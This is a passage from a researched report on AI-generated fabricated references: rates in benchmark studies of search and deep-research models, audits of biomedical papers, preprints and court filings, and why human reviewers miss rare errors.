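Other features of the test push the rate down. Many academic publishers block automated requests, and Rao and colleagues did not count blocked links as failures. Blocked links made up 7 to 17% of the links in the second dataset, depending on the model. The researchers reopened a sample in a real browser and judged that 99.7% of the blocked links were not dead. But in most of these cases the browser also reached a paywall or a block page, which shows that the publisher's website is running, not that the article exists. An invented address on such a site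 could therefore pass, and these sites host much of the scholarly literature.

A working link can also open a different page from the one the citation describes. The published rates are more useful for comparing systems than for estimating how many links are invented.

### Real papers with wrong details

A model can find the right paper and still give a wrong reference to it. Rao and Callison-Burch included the title and author of a real paper in each prompt, so their study of 931 papers measures errors in the details of references and provides little evidence about how often models invent papers. The three models searched the web for 97.4% of the entries. They got 92.7% of fields right for highly cited papers and 82.0% for rarely cited ones, but only 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Page numbers were right for 41% of the recent papers and DOIs for 52%.

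If the models had just copied what they found, the age of a paper should have mattered much less. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on memory even when they search, although search engines may also index new papers poorly. Consulting more sources did not always make a model more accurate. GPT-5 looked at a median of 50 sources per entry and Gemini 3 Flash at eight, yet on recent papers Gemini got 83% of fields right and GPT-5 got 57%.

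Most errors were omissions. The models left out 10.1% of fields and invented 1.8%. An omission misleads nobody, but it can still slow the checker down, because a correct DOI is usually the quickest way to confirm that a paper exists.

The low rates above seem to contradict *GhostCite*, where online search had no consistent effect. The tasks may explain the difference. *GhostCite* asked for up to 30 references at once, so a model may have looked up only some of them, or none. Rao and Callison-Burch asked for one paper at a time and forced search on. Someone who switches on web search and asks for a long reading list can't assume the model looked up every item.

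### The newest systems

The 1 to 2% rate that Amani and colleagues found is the best evidence that fabricated links have become rarer. They analysed conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran separate tests on models released between February and May 2026. Everyday questions are probably easier to find sources for than the research questions Rao and colleagues used, so not all of the difference between the two studies is progress. Developers may also have added link checks like the one Rao and colleagues used to bring dead links below 1%.

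The newest count of papers invented by deep research agents comes from a narrow biomedical task. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, asked seven agents for up to 20 papers from before 2005 that measured how strongly calcium binds to a protein in heart muscle. They ran each agent five times and checked every reference by hand. Five of the agents invented no papers: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mistral 3.5 and Edison, which was built for literature searches.

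The other two agents did far worse. Qwen3.7-Plus invented 27 of its 60 references, and GLM-5.2 invented 20 of 69. Another 31 of Qwen's references described real papers but contained errors, so only two were right. Access to search evidently doesn't guarantee accurate references, and a checker who has learned to trust one agent's references should still check another's.

The zeros should be read with caution because the samples were small. Mistral gave at most 22 different references. If its true fabrication rate were 13%, a sample of that size would still contain no invented references about one time in twenty. By the same reasoning, Opus 4.8's true rate could be nearly 3%, even if the roughly 100 references it listed over five runs were all different. Opus also found, on average, only 54% of the 19 papers that an expert review had used, so anyone who needed a complete list would still have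 had to search for the rest.

### Closed document collections

A system can also search a fixed collection instead of the open web. If it attaches each reference from its own records, it cannot cite a document that does not exist. *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval-augmented language models* (Asai et al., 2026) describes OpenScholar, which answers scientific questions from a store of 45 million open-access papers. Asai and colleagues found no invented papers in its answers, whereas GPT-4o without retrieval invented 78 to 90% of the papers it cited. OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts.

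Legal research tools draw on their publishers' databases of cases and statutes, and some vendors advertised them as free of hallucinated citations. Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions and found that they hallucinated between 17 and 33% of the time. The study counted an answer as hallucinated if it stated something false or cited a source that did not support it. The figure therefore includes answers that cite real cases for rules that are not in them, and it does not measure how often the tools invented cases. A closed collection does not prevent a model from misreading the documents in it, though these tools date from 2024 and newer versions may do better.

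### From missing sources to missing support

For *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran a deep research agent with 14 different models on 130 research questions and paired each claim with the page it cited. They tested whether each link worked, then had a language model judge whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the claim.

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the claim |
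|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on Sonnet 4.5.

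For GPT-5.4, only one of 2,159 link tests failed. At a minute per link, a checker would need 36 hours to test them all and find that one dead link. Checking whether a source supports a claim takes longer, but 52% of the claims failed that check, so at three minutes each, a checker would find a problem about every six minutes.

That last figure depends on a strict test. The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it, did not mention it, or left the judge unsure. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, some of which it may not have been meant to cover. Other evaluators have been more generous. Rao and colleagues report that the benchmark from which they took their 100 questions rated 78% of the citations from OpenAI's deep research agent as accurate, and 94% of those from Claude with search. They also cite a 2023 audit of four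 AI search engines, which found full support for 51.5% of sentences. The methods differ too much for these figures to show whether support has improved.

A model's cited sources seem to support its claims less often when it searches more. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150. The share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% with GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% with Claude Opus 4.6, while the links kept working and the pages stayed on topic. They suggest that a model with too many sources starts to mix them up. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because they don't report how many claims each figure is based on. GPT-5.4's score of 78.6% at two calls could come from as few as 14 claims, 11 of them supported. But support fell with almost every increase in the limit for both models.

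Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced where source support for claims gets lost in three open-source deep research systems. In these systems, several agents search and take notes, and an agent called the orchestrator puts together the final report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the best of the three, the cited sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation. The figures for MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit were 28.5% and 7.1%.

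Agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 1 to 15% of the items sampled. In AI-Q, the agent that merged several documents into research notes made mistakes in 71% of its sentences. But most of the errors in AI-Q's final reports arose at the orchestrator. In about 30% of these, the orchestrator wrote something that its notes did not support. In the rest, the notes supported the sentence, but the orchestrator dropped a citation, gave an incomplete one, or relied on a note that had no source. An automated judge made these classifications, and it agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sampled sentences.

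A claim that fails a support check may still be true. In the conversations and tests that Amani and colleagues analysed, between 14 and 53% of the claims from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok rested on pages the system had found but never cited. To learn whether such a claim is true, a checker has to find the right source without help, which can take much longer than reading the cited one.

The newest systems with published measurements of support are those that Singha Roy and colleagues tested in October 2026. They looked at a subtler failure they call smoothing, in which a report draws a firmer or broader conclusion than its sources justify. For each of a report's main conclusions, of which there were about six or seven, one language model agent searched all the cited documents for supporting evidence and another searched for qualifications and counter-evidence. A language model judge then scored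 each conclusion from 1 to 5. They treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading.

Across four sets of questions, 23 to 32% of conclusions from OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 and Sol 5.6 reached that level, compared with 45 to 60% for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5, and 85 to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. A score of 5, which covers pure invention, was rare, applying to at most about 1% of conclusions from the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

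Smoothing is harder to check than a missing source or an ordinary quotation error. The page cited for a conclusion may well support it, while another document in the same reference list reports the opposite or limits the finding to special conditions. The checker has to read several sources and weigh them against each other, which can rarely be done in three minutes.

### Rates by setup

The rows below give rates for different kinds of error, so only rates for the same kind can be compared. For example, the share of links with no archived copy can be compared between ordinary search and deep research.

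| Setup | Study | What it counted | Rate | Date of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Naser | References that did not closely match a database entry | 11.4% to 56.8% | 2024 to 2025 |
| Ordinary search | Rao and colleagues | Failed links with no archived copy | 3.0% to 8.8% | 2024 to 2025 |
| Ordinary search | Amani and colleagues | Failed links with no archived copy | 1% to 2% | Up to 2026 |
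| Ordinary search | Rao and Callison-Burch | Entries for real papers with at least one wrong or missing field | 49.1% | 2025 to 2026 |
| Deep research | Rao and colleagues | Failed links with no archived copy | 3.5% and 13.3% | 2025 |
| Deep research | Romanov and colleagues | Invented papers | 0% for five agents, 29% and 45% for two | 2026 |
| Deep research | Onweller and colleagues | Claims that the cited page did not support, leading commercial models | 23% to 61% | 2025 to 2026 |
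| Deep research | Singha Roy and colleagues | Main conclusions materially stronger than the sources, commercial systems | 23% to 93% | 2026 |
| Closed collection | Asai and colleagues | Invented papers | None found | 2024 |
| Closed collection | Magesh and colleagues | Answers with a false statement or an unsupportive source | 17% to 33% | 2024 |

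## Fabricated references in published papers and court filings

Newer models fabricate a smaller share of their references, yet more fabricated references are being published. Two research groups have searched millions of papers for references to works that don't exist. Both found a steep rise from mid-2024, but one group's total is many times larger than the other's.

### The audit in The Lancet

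*Fabricated citations*, a May 2026 letter to The Lancet by Topaz and colleagues, reports a screening of about 2.47 million biomedical papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a US government archive. The papers dated from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 and contained 125.6 million references. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the researchers checked only the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, a number that points to an article's entry in the main index of medical research. Their software compared each reference with the entry under its identifier and, if the two didn't match, searched four databases for the cited work. They counted the reference as fabricated if none of the four had it.

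Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, an average of 1.4 per paper. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives 4,406, apparently because two digits were swapped. About 91% of the affected papers had one or two fabricated references, and the other 246 had three or more. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated.

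In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. This rose to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. The last increase is only 11%, so growth may be slowing, but seven weeks of data are too few to be sure.

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that a sample check put the software's precision at 91%, so around 360 of the 4,046 flagged references probably cite real works. The number of fabrications the software missed matters far more, but Topaz and colleagues did not estimate it.

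### A much larger estimate

Yin and colleagues covered PubMed Central and three servers for preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science). They searched for each cited title in two large databases and then in Google Scholar. Such a search always misses some real works because of odd formatting or gaps in the databases, so the researchers took the failure rate just before ChatGPT's release as a baseline and counted only the excess as fabricated.

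By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. For all of 2025, Yin and colleagues estimate 146,932 fabricated references across the four collections.

That total depends on two extrapolations. *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues) shows that the team examined a random tenth of the PubMed Central papers, and they evidently scaled up the result. Their data end in August, so they estimated the last four months of 2025 by extending an exponential curve fitted to the earlier months.

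The method can't identify which individual references are fabricated, and the excess would also include references to real works that became harder to find after 2022 for other reasons. To check the estimates, eight students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection. The share that did not exist was broadly in line with the estimates.

### Why the totals differ

Yin and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central alone in August 2025. That is twice as many in one month as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years of papers from the same archive.

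In late 2025, Topaz and colleagues found fabrications in about 0.013% of the references they checked, roughly a twentieth of the 0.27% that Yin and colleagues estimate. The main reason is probably that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with PubMed identifiers. An invented article has no entry in PubMed, so a reference to it normally has no identifier, unless the model made one up or a publisher's software attached the wrong one. They therefore left out 28.5 million references, which probably include most of the fabrications. For these references to explain the whole gap, a little over 1% of them would have to be fabricated, which is plausible.

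The two groups also counted differently. Topaz and colleagues counted individual references that passed several filters against false alarms, whereas Yin and colleagues estimated an excess for a whole collection. About a third of the larger total comes from the preprint servers, which Topaz and colleagues did not cover.

A smaller investigation agrees better with the larger estimate. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes how Nature's news team and the company Grounded AI used software to rank about 4,000 publications from 2025, by five large publishers, by how suspicious their references looked. Reporters then checked the top 100 by hand, and 65 of these had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. That is at least one publication in 62, compared with one in 458 in the Lancet audit for the same year. The true rate could be higher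 because nobody checked the other 3,900 by hand. If the rate of one in 62 held everywhere, more than 110,000 of the year's roughly seven million scholarly publications would be affected.

The Lancet audit is therefore a poor guide to the total but good evidence of the trend, because Topaz and colleagues applied the same narrow test to every year. Smaller studies that relied more on manual checking also found increases. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) counted a reference as fabricated only if repeated manual searches failed to find it and some of its details were demonstrably false. They found three such references at the main US conference on computing education in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers had at least one.

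### What moderators and journals removed

arXiv's moderators decide whether a submission is suitable without reviewing it in full. Using nearly 31,000 rejected submissions, Yin and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of references to nonexistent works passed moderation. The moderators don't audit reference lists, so they probably removed most of the other 21% by rejecting papers that looked poor for other reasons.

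Journals removed an even smaller share of the fabricated references from the papers they accepted. Yin and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. In the formula for undetected errors, s(1 − m) was about 15% for everyone who worked on the paper between preprint and publication, taken together. The data don't show whether the remaining references were published because nobody looked them up or because somebody checked them and accepted them.

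The comparison leaves out papers that journals rejected, so journals may stop more fabrications than it suggests. Joe Shockman, Grounded AI's chief executive, told Naddaf and Quill that the company's software flags about ten times as many suspicious references in submissions as in published work. The company sells the software to publishers, and editors reject many manuscripts for unrelated reasons, which removes fabrications nobody noticed. Both findings can be true if journals reject many of the worst manuscripts but rarely correct the reference lists of those they accept.

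Reviewers also have little reason to check references when so few are fabricated. At 0.27%, about one reference in 370 is fabricated, so a reviewer who spent a minute on each would take around six hours to find one. The rate is higher in submissions, but most reviewers will still read several papers without finding a fabricated reference.

### What drove the rise

One can split the number of fabricated references in print into five parts:

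**F = P × a × r × e × q**

Here P is the number of papers, a is the share whose authors take references from AI, and r is the number of references they take per paper. The error rate e is the share of those references that the model fabricated, and q is the share of fabrications that authors, reviewers and editors let through. As the table shows, the evidence for e is very different from the evidence for q.

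| Part | Evidence | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Papers (P) | Publication counts are rising | Measured |
| Share using AI for references (a) | Fields with more AI-like abstracts have more fabrications | Inferred from writing style |
| References taken from AI (r) | Reference lists are getting longer | Length measured, AI's part unknown |
| Error rate (e) | Newer models usually fabricate less in tests | Measured in tests, not in authors' actual use |
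| Passed by authors (part of q) | Many researchers say they copy references unchecked | Inferred from a small survey |
| Passed by moderators and journals (part of q) | 78.8% on arXiv, 85.3% from bioRxiv to print | Estimated, but not year by year |

The Lancet figures rose about 14-fold between 2023 and early 2026, from roughly 4 to 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Because these are rates per paper, growth in the number of papers can't explain the rise. If the error rate halved over that time, the product of a, r and q must have risen about 28-fold. Reviewers and editors probably account for little of this, because checking references was never a standard part of peer review. So authors must have taken many more references from AI, checked far fewer of them, or both.

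The evidence on AI use is indirect. Yin and colleagues ran a detector of AI-written text on arXiv abstracts and found a correlation of 0.44 between AI use and fabrication across subfields, so AI use in abstracts accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in fabrication between subfields. The detector also can't show whether an author who polished an abstract with AI asked it for references too.

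There is even less evidence on authors' checking. In *GhostCite*'s survey of 97 researchers, which Tay cites, 41.5% said they copy and paste bibliographic entries without checking them. Checks can also fail. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found that a paper in a dental journal cited a garbled version of one of his preprints and listed *Nature* as the journal. One of the paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that they had verified all the references ChatGPT suggested, and that this one had slipped in during drafting.

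ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but fabrications did not start to climb steeply until mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues point to the 100 to 200 days between submission and publication. If the first affected papers were written quickly, that delay would put their publication in mid-2023. It also can't explain why the rise came just as late on arXiv, where papers appear without waiting for a journal. Yin and colleagues suggest that the rise came when AI tools began to search for sources and compile citations automatically. If so, tools with a lower error rate may have increased the total number of fabricated references by supplying many more references, but nobody has measured this directly.

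Senior authors whose papers contain fabricated references also publish more than they used to. Before 2023, they had published 27 to 73% fewer papers than comparable authors, depending on the collection, but by 2025 they had largely caught up. Yin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI has helped inexperienced or careless researchers write more papers.

Paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts, may account for part of the increase. Topaz and colleagues found the same two authors at the core of 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as varied as gene editing and gut bacteria. These papers averaged only 1.4 fabrications each, so the low number in most affected papers doesn't show that the cause was honest carelessness. Paper mills can also use chatbots, so the two explanations overlap. Naddaf and Quill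 report that nobody knows how large the mills' share is.

Authors also copy references from each other, so once a fabricated reference is in print, other papers can repeat it without any new error by a model. Yin and colleagues found that Google Scholar's stub records for nonexistent works are becoming more common. Because they accepted a title as real if it appeared in at least three records, their estimate leaves out the most widely copied fabrications.

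### Court filings since Mata v. Avianca

The first widely known court case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to research a brief and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* notes that the judge was punishing them for their conduct after the fake citations were discovered as well as for the original mistake.

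Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions worldwide that deal with AI-hallucinated material. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,455 by 17 May 2026. On 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

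By these counts, the database grew by about five decisions a day both from December to May and from May to October. Growth was fast but no longer accelerating, though some additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

Most of the American entries involve people who represented themselves. Vaquill counted 885 of these and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

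The count can't show how common fabricated citations are in court filings. A case enters the database only if somebody notices the fabrication and a court discusses it, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings go unchallenged. Since *Mata*, judges and opposing lawyers have known what to look for, so the count could rise even if the share of filings with fabrications stayed the same. The audits of scientific papers don't have this problem, because the researchers searched every year's papers in the same way.

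The database also includes real cases that lawyers misquoted or misdescribed, and many entries record a warning but no penalty. Lawyers who use specialist legal tools can still end up with fabricated citations. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the appeals court wrote in April 2026 that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal publishers.

### Who has to check

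New rules mostly make the person who submits the text responsible for checking it. arXiv now bans authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they failed to check AI-generated content, and it counts hallucinated references as such evidence. After the ban, a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept a paper before they can post it on arXiv. Tay notes that the head of arXiv's computer science section announced this in posts on X, not on a formal page of the site. The organisers of ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, rejected every submission in which they found a hallucinated reference.

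American lawyers were already responsible for what they sign. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one state's court rules that requires filings to include a verification that the cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited", so checking that a case exists is not enough. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring a special AI certificate for all filings but decided against it. In June 2026 another federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and required their firm to certify its filings for two years.

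Even with these rules, other people still have to check references. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She runs each reference list through plagiarism software and looks up the suspicious entries by hand, which she did not do before 2025, so her checking increased while the models' error rates were falling.

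In court, the other side's lawyers often do the checking, and judges can make the offender pay for it. A New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered false AI-generated citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Such orders shift the cost to the person who caused it but don't reduce the time spent checking.

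Published papers need further work once someone finds a fabricated reference. At the time of the Lancet audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Two former medical journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argue that journals should retract every such paper. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction may be fairer if one or two fabricated references are incidental to the findings. This approach is gentler on honest authors but takes more work, because an editor has to read each paper and judge how much the reference matters.

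The rules for authors and lawyers don't depend on how often the model is wrong, so a better model doesn't reduce the number of references authors and lawyers have to check. The American Bar Association's guidance is more flexible because the level of verification can depend on the tool and the task. But it doesn't specify an error rate at which a lawyer may check less, so a lawyer who skips a check bears the risk of being wrong.

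## Why reviewers overlook rare errors

Most fabricated references get past moderators and journals, perhaps partly because they are rare. In many search tasks, people miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. If the same is true of reviewers, they will miss a larger share of errors as models improve, which will cancel part of the gain from a lower error rate.

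The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this effect in 2005 with simulated baggage screening. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to Chen and Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016). But because targets were 50 times rarer, the number missed still fell by about 92%.

Professionals also miss more when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms with known outcomes, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of all the mammograms read in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. At those rates, radiologists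 reading 1,000 mammograms would miss 60 of 500 cancers when half the mammograms show cancer, and three of 10 when 1% do.

The two settings differed in more than rarity. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were being tested, which may have made them look harder. But Evans and colleagues expected them to be more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

### Sensitivity and the threshold for flagging

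Signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions, measures separately how well people can tell targets from non-targets and how readily they raise an alarm. Suppose a reviewer reads a reference list without looking anything up and forms an impression of how suspicious each entry is. Fabricated references seem more suspicious on average, but some real ones seem more suspicious than some fabricated ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion levels of the two groups, in standard deviations. The threshold, also called the criterion, is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer flags an entry. Raising it reduces false alarms (real references flagged) but increases misses (fabricated references not flagged).

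If the impressions in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the threshold with the lowest total cost is

**x = d′/2 + ln((1 − e) / (k × e)) / d′**

Here x is the reviewer's cutoff, measured from the average for real references; e is the error rate; and k is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The reviewer misses every fabricated reference that falls below x.

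The table uses a sensitivity of 2, which means that a reviewer shown one real and one fabricated reference side by side would pick out the fabricated one 92% of the time.

| Error rate | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Best threshold | Miss rate | Undetected errors, % of all references | False alarms, % of all references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 | 16% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
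| 10% | 1 | 2.1 | 54% | 5.4% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.3 | 90% | 0.9% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.0 | 16% | 0.16% | 15.7% |

A reviewer who considers missing a fabricated reference and flagging a real one equally bad will miss 16% of fabricated references when they make up 50% of the list, but 90% when they make up 1%, despite being just as good at telling the two apart. Most suspicious-looking entries in a nearly clean list are real, so it makes sense to demand more evidence before flagging one. The number of undetected errors still falls, from 79 to nine per 1,000 references.

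The review also becomes almost useless. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer who flagged nothing would make ten mistakes per 1,000 references, while one who used the best threshold for flagging would make about 9.5.

Lowering the error rate can increase undetected errors if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. In this example, cutting the error rate from 50% to 35% raises undetected errors slightly, from 7.9% to 8.6% of all references. But a miss rate that starts at 16% can grow at most about sixfold before it reaches 100%, so cutting the error rate by more than that factor must reduce undetected errors.

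In the last row, a miss is treated as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold returns to 1.0 and the miss rate to 16%, but the reviewer now flags about 19 real references for every fabricated one. At a minute per lookup, the reviewer spends about 20 minutes for each fabrication found, not counting the time spent skimming.

### What changes when targets are rare

Real people shift their thresholds in the same direction as the theory's ideal reviewer. The largest meta-analysis so far, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), pools 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison is between searches for rare targets (present in 1 to 30% of displays) and searches for common ones (40 to 60%).

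The threshold was 1.80 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.46 to 2.14. These standard deviations measure how much people differ from one another, so the figure can't be compared directly with those in the table above. If thresholds follow a normal distribution, about 96% of people searching for rare targets have a higher threshold than the average person searching for common ones. Sensitivity hardly changed, with an estimated difference of 0.13 standard deviations and a confidence interval that included zero.

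The mammography study is a partial exception. If we treat the radiologists as a single observer, their miss and false alarm rates imply a sensitivity of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic. So in the clinic they may have been somewhat worse at recognising cancers, as well as more reluctant to report them.

The true average shift may be smaller than 1.80. Shifts were larger in small studies than in big ones, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the tasks are a likelier explanation, but they also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. The results vary so much that a new study might find a shift anywhere from 0.1 to 3.5 standard deviations.

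In most of the experiments, 2% to 5% of displays had a target. Fabricated references in published papers are much rarer. Yin and colleagues estimate a rate of 0.27% in PubMed Central, and few experiments have tested rates that low. One that did used data from a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

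In this range, rarer targets could mean more misses in total. If an item appears in 1% of bags and players miss it 8% of the time, they miss it 0.8 times per 1,000 bags. If it appears in 0.15% of bags and they miss it 73% of the time, they miss it 1.1 times per 1,000 bags. These frequencies are the boundaries of the two groups, not their averages, and the rare items may have been harder to recognise, so the comparison shows only that the number of misses doesn't necessarily fall as targets become rarer.

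### Feedback and wandering attention

People raise their thresholds more if they learn after every display whether they were right. In the meta-analysis, such feedback increased the shift by 0.97 standard deviations, although the confidence interval was wide (0.08 to 1.86). This is probably because someone who keeps hearing "correct, nothing there" soon learns how rare the targets are. Feedback at the end of a block of displays had no clear effect, but only one publication had tested it.

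Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards, identifying cancerous blood cells and matching unfamiliar faces, in which people became more cautious about reporting rare targets only when they received feedback. In some sorting tasks the effect reverses, and people who get no feedback start to include more borderline cases as clear examples become rarer. A reviewer who rarely sees an invented reference might similarly start to treat a misspelt title as a serious problem, which would create extra work.

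Mind wandering, as well as a higher threshold, seems to make people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a T among L shapes in 1,420 displays, without feedback. A target appeared in 10% of the displays for 27 people and in half for the other 33. After one display in four, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. On displays with a target, the group for whom targets were rare also reported more mind wandering.

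Dewis and colleagues compared statistical models of how often people found the target. The best model used only mind wandering, not how common targets were, but their fullest model still showed a direct effect of rarity. They conclude that mind wandering explains much, but not all, of the low-prevalence effect. They asked people about their attention but did not manipulate it, so something else, such as tiredness, could have caused both the mind wandering and the misses.

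Other evidence suggests that lapses of attention matter. *Error-prone states in visual search*, a conference abstract, reports that errors in several older datasets came in clusters, especially in tasks without feedback. A reviewer who overlooks one fabricated reference may therefore overlook others nearby in the list. A higher threshold at least reduces false alarms, but a lapse has no such benefit. In the experiment by Dewis and colleagues, people whose minds had wandered made more false alarms as well as more misses.

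### From search displays to reference lists

None of these experiments used references, and how far the results apply to them depends on how a reviewer checks. Skimming a list for entries that look wrong is close to visual search. The list stays in view as long as the reader likes, as a medical scan does. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts such scans with the brief signals in older attention studies, which people could miss by looking away. The low-prevalence effect probably applies to skimming, although nobody knows how sensitive reviewers are to errors when they judge references by eye.

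The rarity of errors should matter much less when the reviewer looks up each reference, because a database record is far better evidence than an impression. In the theory's terms, a lookup raises sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 5, and if misses and false alarms are equally bad, the miss rate is 0.6% at a 50% error rate and 5.7% at a 1% error rate. That is about a ninefold rise, but at the 1% error rate the reviewer misses only about one fabrication in every 1,750 references. One medical experiment also suggests that the effect is weak when targets are easy to recognise. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found that even novices did not miss a larger share of lesions when lesions were rare, and suggests that the task may have been too easy.

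The threshold also matters when a lookup gives an unclear result, such as a paper with a similar title, a Google Scholar stub, or no match. A reviewer who believes that almost every reference is real tends to blame a typing error or a gap in the database, and is usually right. But the few fabricated references that produce these unclear results are the most likely to be missed.

For now, the low-prevalence effect is mainly a concern for existence checks, where errors have become rare. A shift in the threshold could do more harm in support checks, which leave more room for judgement, but tests by Onweller and colleagues showed that unsupported claims are still far from rare.

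Reviewers of AI text seldom find out what they missed, which should weaken the effect. However, people can also learn in other ways that errors are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The students practised with feedback and then worked without it, but before each block they learned what share of the cells would be cancerous. When the share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. A headline that calls hallucinated references a thing of the past may influence reviewers in a similar way.

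Looking up references also gives reviewers some feedback, because each successful lookup confirms that the reference was real. After a few hundred lookups, a reviewer will know that fabrications are rare and may decide to check fewer references, which is a separate problem from overlooking errors.

### What reduces the miss rate

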